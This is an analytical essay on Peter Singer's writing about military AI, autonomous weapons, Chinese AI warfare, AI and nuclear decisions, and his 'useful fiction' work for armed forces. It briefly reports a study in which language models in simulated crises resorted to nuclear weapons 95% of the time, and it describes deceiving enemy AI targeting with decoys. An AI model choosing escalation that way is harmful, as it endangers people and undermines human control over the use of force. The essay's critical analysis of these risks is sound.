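But Singer does not expect software to settle the ethics of war. Some roboticists had proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would block unlawful attacks, and in 2012 he dismissed it as "vapourware". He said that even a working one could not determine how to respond to a sniper in Somalia who fired from behind two women while four children lay on top of him. His claim at the time that AI could not tell an apple from a tomato is long out of date, but the sniper is a hard case even for someone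 who can see everything perfectly.

By 2024 he thought the hypothetical questions had become real. In *The AI revolution is already here*, published that year in Defense One, he pointed to Ukraine's Saker Scout, a drone built to find and attack 64 types of Russian target without human control when jamming cuts its link. He also discussed Lavender, an Israeli system. Soldiers told *+972 Magazine* that it scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to Hamas and marked some 37,000 as suspects. The Israeli military disputed this and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

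Singer argues that attempts to ban such weapons failed because "the tech is just too darn useful". A month earlier, a column in the Taipei Times (2024) had argued that the United States should back a ban and persuade China to do the same. Most states gave up anti-personnel landmines despite their usefulness, but in 2025 several of Russia's neighbours began leaving the treaty banning them, which tends to support Singer's argument.

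If bans are unrealistic, accountability for mistakes matters a great deal. In an interview with the *Asahi Shimbun*, excerpted in New America's *Peter Singer* (2024), Singer said AI raises a question of "machine permissibility", or what a machine may do as opposed to a person. The interview's title, "Humans must be held responsible for decisions AI weapons make", states his position on blame. He applies it to Lavender by asking who accepted a reported error rate of 10% and who decided how many civilian deaths to tolerate. He wants the people who made those choices to be held politically and legally responsible.

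That works well for a threshold that an officer set, but less well for an error that entered a system during training, years before the strike. Laurie Blank, a law professor quoted in Responsible Statecraft, calls this "temporal accountability collapse", because by the time someone dies the link to the original human mistake is hard to trace. Filler (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that AI systems can leave better records than soldiers' memories do. But Filler also distinguishes a record of what happened from accountability, which requires a person who must answer for it. Singer has the right principle, but a court would still need a rule for dividing blame among the programmer, the commander and the operator.

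### Chinese military AI

Singer has since written a series of articles on the Chinese armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), several with Tye Graham. *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes a system from the arms maker Norinco that uses live data from drones to track targets and draw up strike plans.

The two returned to the subject that November in *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (Defense One, 2025), which opens with an exercise in the Gobi Desert. One side used AI-assisted targeting to destroy what looked like the other's artillery, but the guns were decoys. Firing at them revealed the attackers' own positions, and they lost more than half of their fire units. Chinese military writers want to attack the data, algorithms and computing power of an enemy's AI simultaneously. They also worry about their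 own officers' dependence on machines, and suggest war games in which officers practise overruling bad advice.

Singer and Graham want American forces to train against such tricks and to keep humans "on top of the loop", which they say a Pentagon directive already requires. The directive actually calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not require a person to approve each attack.

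*Inside China's nascent, AI-powered military logistics system* (Defense One, 2025) describes how the PLA is joining sensors, shared warehouses, planning software and cargo drones into one supply network. Singer concludes that the network could keep troops supplied under fire, but that its data hubs would be important targets in a war. Much of the evidence in these articles comes from Chinese military newspapers and companies' advertising, so it is better evidence of what the PLA wants than of what would work in battle.

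### AI and nuclear war

In February 2026, newspapers reported on a King's College London study in which language models running simulated crises turned to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. Singer replied in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that the situation in such studies is very unlikely to arise, because no government is likely to let a machine make the launch decision.

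He admits that some of his reasons could stop applying. An enemy can still fool AI systems with false data, and there are no nuclear wars to train them on. American law calls for a human in the loop, and in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch. Singer considers only the political reason permanent. Elected leaders are too confident in their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives, and voters would punish them for trying. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power.

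He adds that armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in four weeks, many of them moving, and needed software to keep up. But nuclear targets are mostly large and chosen in advance. A study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's People's Liberation Army found none for nuclear decisions.

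Singer nevertheless thinks AI is making humans more likely to start a nuclear war. One reason is an arms race in which second place looks worthless. Germany built 17 capital ships to Britain's 29 before the First World War and remained a threat, and China deters the United States with about 16% as many warheads, but leaders doubt that they could live with such a gap in AI. Leaders may also miscalculate, since fake images have already misled heads of state and nobody can count an enemy's AI capability as they would its tanks. If they misunderstand a new technology, they may believe, as many did in 1914, that it favours whoever strikes first. Finally, Singer says AI-guided hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre around defences, could cut the time for deciding on a response from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. He would rather regulate those missiles than pursue "purely symbolic measures" against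 letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin had also worried that leaders would have less time to decide, but they drew the opposite conclusion. In "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'", a 2019 article for *War on the Rocks*, they argued that warning times were becoming too short for a president to respond, and that the United States might therefore need an AI-based system with responses decided in advance. In the 1980s a similar fear had led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter, a system that could pass on the launch order if an attack had killed the leadership. Soviet planners kept a few officers in the chain, which supports Singer's view, but they automated much of the rest. His confidence that leaders will never delegate the decision is hard to reconcile with his warning that they may soon have only minutes to make it.

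A leader could also make a fatal mistake without delegating anything, by believing a false warning. Singer argued in *Wired for War* that people under pressure defer to computers, yet he now expects presidents not to follow a machine's advice against their own judgement.

The warning about missiles is also open to question. Cameron Tracy and David Wright calculated in 2020 that existing satellites could detect hypersonic gliders for most of their flight, and that ballistic missiles on low trajectories would arrive sooner. If they are right, regulating gliders would give leaders less extra time than Singer hopes.

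Horowitz (2026), writing a few months before Singer's article, questioned the wider assumption that AI must make nuclear war more likely. He observed that such arguments usually assume uncertainty will lead to bad choices, when leaders who know that AI is risky might use it more cautiously in early warning and strike planning. Singer's examples from 1914 and the Cold War show that overconfidence is possible, but in all of them things went wrong or nearly did. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, is closer to Singer on the danger of speed. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he described a possible future in which combat becomes too fast for people to respond, and asked how anyone would end a war fought at that pace.

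## Co-authored books, useful fiction and advice to government

Singer has co-authored four books, two of them novels written with August Cole. He and Cole have built a company around their way of writing fiction, and its main clients include armed forces.

### Four books, three co-authors

Singer wrote *Cybersecurity and Cyberwar* (2014) with Allan Friedman, who had worked at Brookings on the economics and policy of information security and brought technical knowledge to the book. It is a primer in question-and-answer form. Its main claim is that cybersecurity depends on people and incentives as much as on computers, so leaders can't leave it to technicians. Writing in *Wired* in August 2014, Singer called for a "CDC for Cybercrime", modelled on the American agency that tracks diseases.

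Cole had covered the defence industry for the *Wall Street Journal*, and from 2014 to 2017 he directed an Atlantic Council project on what art and fiction could add to thinking about war. *Ghost Fleet* (2015), his first novel with Singer, describes a war between the United States and an alliance of China and Russia. As New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military* summarises the plot, officers and tycoons have replaced the Chinese Communist Party. They disable American satellites, attack Pearl Harbor and occupy Hawaii. Hackers ground the F-35 fighters through microchips made in China, and the Americans fall back on rusty old warships that signal to each other with lights.

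The plot is based on the argument that America's best weapons depend on satellites, networks and foreign parts that an enemy could attack first. According to the CIA's *Review Ghost Fleet*, Singer drew heavily on *Wired for War* and his book with Friedman, and the novel has nearly 400 endnotes. He told The Intercept (2015) that he and Cole had also interviewed destroyer captains, Chinese generals and anonymous hackers.

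Emerson Brooking, then a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, worked with Singer on online propaganda and conflict. In *LikeWar* (2018) they argue that social media has become a battlefield, where armies and terrorists compete for attention using the same techniques as celebrities, and ordinary users join in whenever they share a post. An early example in the book is the fall of Mosul in 2014, when Islamic State publicised its advance with a hashtag and the Iraqi garrison fled. The hashtag's effect is hard to judge, because corruption had already left the garrison far below its official strength.

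*Burn-In* (2020), again with Cole, follows an FBI agent who tests a police robot while hunting a terrorist in a future Washington. Singer and Cole argue that automation will destroy jobs, raise unsettled legal and ethical questions and create new targets for attack. In the ASU News article *AI may present a different kind of revolution*, Singer cited research estimates that automation would replace 9% to 47% of occupations within two decades. The best-known studies with those figures estimated how many jobs machines could technically do, not how many they would take.

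### What useful fiction is

Singer and Cole call their method useful fiction, or FICINT, short for "fictional intelligence". The name FICINT imitates HUMINT and SIGINT, the intelligence agencies' terms for information from human sources and intercepted signals. In *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*, a 2020 article in a Queen's University journal, they define the method as a hybrid of story and research meant "both to entertain and educate".

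Under their rules, the story takes place in the real world, no more than a generation or two ahead, and every technology in it must already exist or be in development. The characters must be people who could plausibly be there, and their plans must sometimes go wrong. The authors research the subject as they would for non-fiction and list their sources. In *Burn-In*, the FBI agent's glasses show her data from face recognition cameras, but her network connects badly with the Washington police's older equipment because the two forces have separate budgets.

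Useful fiction differs from science fiction, whose writers can invent technology and don't need sources. It also differs from forecasting, where a forecaster gives the probability of an event, so others can check the forecast later. Planners usually write scenarios in outline, often several at once, while a useful fiction story follows one future through a few people's eyes. A story's author decides what every side does, whereas the players in a war game make those decisions and may reach an outcome the designer never considered.

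Singer and Cole have been inconsistent about whether they are predicting anything. A 2015 Small Wars Journal article on *Ghost Fleet* reported that they wanted readers to treat the novel as fiction, not prediction. In their 2020 article, they wrote that useful fiction can be "an act of prediction" and that its value may lie in what it prevents. By 2025 they were collecting "Ghost Fleet moments" that had come true. The method cannot be shown to fail if correct guesses count as foresight and wrong ones may count as prevention.

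### Building *Operation LOCK-IN*

The Joint Special Operations University, which trains American special operations forces, published a useful fiction story in June 2026, Cole and Singer's *Operation LOCK-IN* (2026). Singer had explained how they built it at a conference the month before. The slides for his talk, Singer's *Envisioning the Future of SOF Warfare* (2026), describe roughly these steps:

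1. **The request.** US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) asked for a scenario that combined analysis of real trends with a story.
2. **The research.** The authors studied technologies likely to matter in the 2030s, the ways in which China and other rivals expect to win wars, and SOCOM's own strengths, such as its presence in over 140 countries. One Chinese idea they used is "dissipative warfare", which means keeping order at home while creating disorder in the enemy's system.
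3. **The enemy's fear.** They asked what China's leaders fear most, and chose threats to internal order, to supply chains and to the leaders' own interests.
4. **The mission.** They designed an operation that would exploit those fears and that only SOCOM could carry out.
5. **The scenes.** Around 2030, China is about to attack an American ally. A SEAL team swims through the harbour of Dar es Salaam and fixes a mine to a Chinese freighter carrying rare earth minerals. The mine will explode only if the ship moves. Hundreds of other teams trap similar targets around the world, to frighten Beijing out of attacking.
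6. **The discussion.** Readers then consider what doctrine, training and technology such an operation would need.

Since the mission had to be one that only SOCOM could perform, the story was unlikely to show that SOCOM was the wrong choice. The slides also have no step for working out how China would respond. Mining merchant ships in neutral ports might deter an attack, but China's leaders could also see it as the first act of the war. A war game with a separate team playing China would be a better way to explore that risk.

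### The company and the Army novel

Singer and Cole founded Useful Fiction LLC in 2021. It sells commissioned stories, illustrated books, workshops and talks. They said in *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later*, a September 2025 interview for the website War on the Rocks, that they had worked with more than 60 partners, including every American military service.

In 2023 Britain's Ministry of Defence published *Stories from Tomorrow*, eight stories it had commissioned from them. Useful Fiction's *Full Content for LLMs*, a text version of the company's website, wrongly calls it a US Army commission. The two also edited *The Fourth Age*, an anthology for American special operations forces, and SOCOM's commander wrote the foreword. In February 2026 Defense One (2026) gave them a column called "Fictional Intelligence".

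Their largest known commission, the novel *Task Force Talon*, does not seem to have been published. Army Times reported that Singer presented it at an Army association conference in October 2024 and promised more information "in coming months". The reporter disclosed that she had worked as a consultant for Useful Fiction. The hero is an officer who joins a hard-fought war in an allied country, and the plot is meant to teach the Army's main operations manual, Field Manual 3-0. In September 2025 the authors said they had "just completed" the book. It was missing from the list on Singer's website in June 2026, and a later biography there still credits him with seven books.

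### Evidence that it works

*Thinking The Unthinkable* is an essay with no participants, comparison group or measured results, although Singer's website calls it a "Study on Useful Fiction for Canadian military". Much of its evidence is the authors' own experience with *Ghost Fleet*. They write that they have briefed more than 75 organisations on the novel's lessons. They also tell of an admiral who yawned in a Joint Chiefs of Staff meeting room because he had stayed up late reading the book. The admiral next to him decided to read it, which they say eventually led to an investigation to fix a weakness described in the plot. The essay names neither the admirals nor the weakness.

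For scholarly support they cite a 2017 article by Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave on "synthetic experiences", meaning what people learn about world politics from fiction. In the passage they quote, Daniel and Musgrave say only that the novel "may be more effective at converting readers" than ordinary arguments. Useful Fiction goes much further on its website, saying that studies have found such experiences more powerful than academic sources, even in influencing what policymakers do.

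Experiments on other kinds of fiction give mixed results. Greg Currie's *Papers on learning from fiction* summarizes experiments on stories about animals. In one experiment with 290 participants, people who read fiction reported more concern for animal welfare than people who read non-fiction, but they were no more willing to donate. This is awkward for Singer and Cole, who argue that emotion makes people act. *Bad readers or bad sci fi* (2018) recounts Chris Gavaler and Dan Johnson's finding that a science fiction setting made people read with less effort and understand less. That result may not apply to a novel set in Hawaii, and it somewhat supports Singer and Cole's preference for familiar places.

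A better test would be to give some officers a story and others a report with the same content, then compare what they remembered and decided. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) proposes a similar approach to studying future technologies, in which researchers assign people to controlled versions of a future and measure their attitudes and behaviour.

The fiction's effect on military discussions is easier to document than its effect on planning decisions. *Ghost Fleet* led to workshops in the Marine Corps, according to Army Times. An Australian general, Ana Duncan, wrote in the foreword to Silkstone's *Autonomous Gauntlet* (2026), also military fiction, that *Ghost Fleet* had "influenced US capability debates". In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to improve the country's cyber defences, opened its 182-page report with a story by Singer and Cole about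 a congressional staffer after a disastrous attack. Useful Fiction quotes the commission's co-chairman, Mike Gallagher, as saying that the story made the stakes clear to every reader. Congress later adopted many of the commission's proposals, but there is no way to separate the story's effect from the report's.

The authors' favourite example is Ghost Fleet, a $3.6 billion Navy programme for unmanned ships. The name may come from the novel, but "ghost fleet" was already a common nickname for the Navy's reserve ships, and even a borrowed name would not show that the book affected the plan. In the 2025 interview they made a larger claim, that useful fiction had helped win approval for "literally billion-dollar investments", but they did not name any.

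When asked in the same interview which of the novel's predictions had not developed as expected, they listed successes, including closer ties between China and Russia and a space-obsessed billionaire involved in national security. The only shortcoming they mentioned was that they had written too little about information warfare and political division in the United States.

### Vivid stories and paying clients

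A detailed story can seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can never be more likely than either one alone.

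Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, warn policymakers about using fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI and other new technologies. Singer and Cole reply that useful fiction is only one tool, best combined with others, and that their rules keep stories plausible. But endnotes may worsen the problem that Montgomery and Nelson warn about. A source can show that a microchip could hide a flaw, but not how likely China is to exploit that flaw on the same day that it blinds the satellites and lands in Hawaii.

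A *Financial Times* column, reposted by Today in the Markets as *'Fictional intelligence' can blind us to real-world dangers*, raised two other objections. The first, borrowed from the novelist Ursula Le Guin, is that science fiction describes the writer's own time, not the future. Singer partly rejected this, pointing to the time he and Cole had spent on British military history and with serving officers. He mostly accepted the second, that stories about remote futures distract from present dangers. He said that many disasters, such as Pearl Harbor and the September 11 attacks, had been predictable, but people had ignored the signs.

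Armed forces commission many of the stories, and they benefit from stories about frightening enemies and impressive new weapons. The Danish literary scholar Anders Engberg-Pedersen, quoted in *The war and the future, fictional or not* (2022), compares *Ghost Fleet* with an earlier writer's attempt to create "the ultimate enemy image of the French". A Chinese officer who reviewed the novel thought it was meant to justify an American military build-up. Singer and Cole answered that the war in the book goes badly for the United States.

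That is a weak reply, because a story of defeat can be a strong argument for more weapons. In *The Battle of Dorking* (1871), George Chesney, a British officer who wanted army reform, imagined a successful German invasion of England. The authors' rule that plans must fail is a better safeguard. Commissioned stories can also criticise the client. Audacy's *Special ops command publishes fictional anthology* discusses a scenario in which the main threat to a well-equipped soldier is constant interference from his own commanders.

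### Advising government and companies

According to his website, Singer coordinated the defence policy task force of Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign. Such groups draft positions and answer a candidate's questions. A campaign is not part of the government, so the role would normally have no official record.

Singer also reports three appointments to official advisory bodies:

- **The Transformation Advisory Group** gave outside advice to Joint Forces Command, which ran joint training and experiments for the American services until the Pentagon closed it in 2011.
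- **The Advisory Committee on International Communications and Information Policy** advises the State Department on subjects such as telecommunications and the internet.
- **The National Security Agency's advisory board** gives outside advice to the agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks.

The evidence for all three, and for his "Mad Scientist" title, comes from Singer's own biographies, not official records. The Army programme behind the title collects outsiders' ideas through conferences, writing contests and a blog. Members of such bodies advise but do not make policy.

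A newer biography on Singer's website says the secretary of defense named him to the Defense Policy Board, a more prominent group that advises the Pentagon's leaders. The site's June 2026 text did not mention this. The newer biography also leaves out the Transformation Advisory Group, so it may name the wrong group. Without a Pentagon announcement, the claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

In February 2023 Singer testified before a House Armed Services subcommittee chaired by Gallagher, whose cyber commission had used Singer's story. He called his statement *What Would Winning Look Like?* and lists it on his website under useful fiction.

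He also names three companies that he has advised: Skydio, an American drone maker that sells to the US Army; Zignal, which analyses social media; and SITE 525. He has consulted for film studios and for the video game series *Call of Duty*. The Skydio and Zignal roles could create a conflict of interest, because he writes about drones and online influence for readers who may buy such products. He discloses the roles but does not give dates or say how the companies paid him.

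### Arizona State and New America

Singer teaches in an online master's programme at Arizona State University. ASU News describes it as an interdisciplinary, 30-credit degree that trains students to think critically about conflict and international security. Singer has also given talks for the university's Center on the Future of War, including one on *Burn-In* in May 2020.

His work at New America has continued the argument of *LikeWar*. A July 2021 report, *Teaching Cyber Citizenship*, treats online misinformation as a problem for schools as well as security agencies. It proposes teaching students how to judge sources, behave responsibly online and protect themselves from manipulation. Earlier that year Singer had called for similar training in the armed forces. This approach does not require a government to decide what people may post, but it works slowly and leaves the platforms' incentives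 unchanged.

In June 2025 New America published Singer's report *The Future of Deception in War*, which draws lessons from the war in Ukraine. Drones and satellites have made it much harder to hide an army there, but Ukraine still surprised Russia near Kharkiv in 2022 and in the Kursk region in 2024. In the *Washington Post* in September 2025, he warned that wars of deception were becoming the norm and that the United States was not ready for them.
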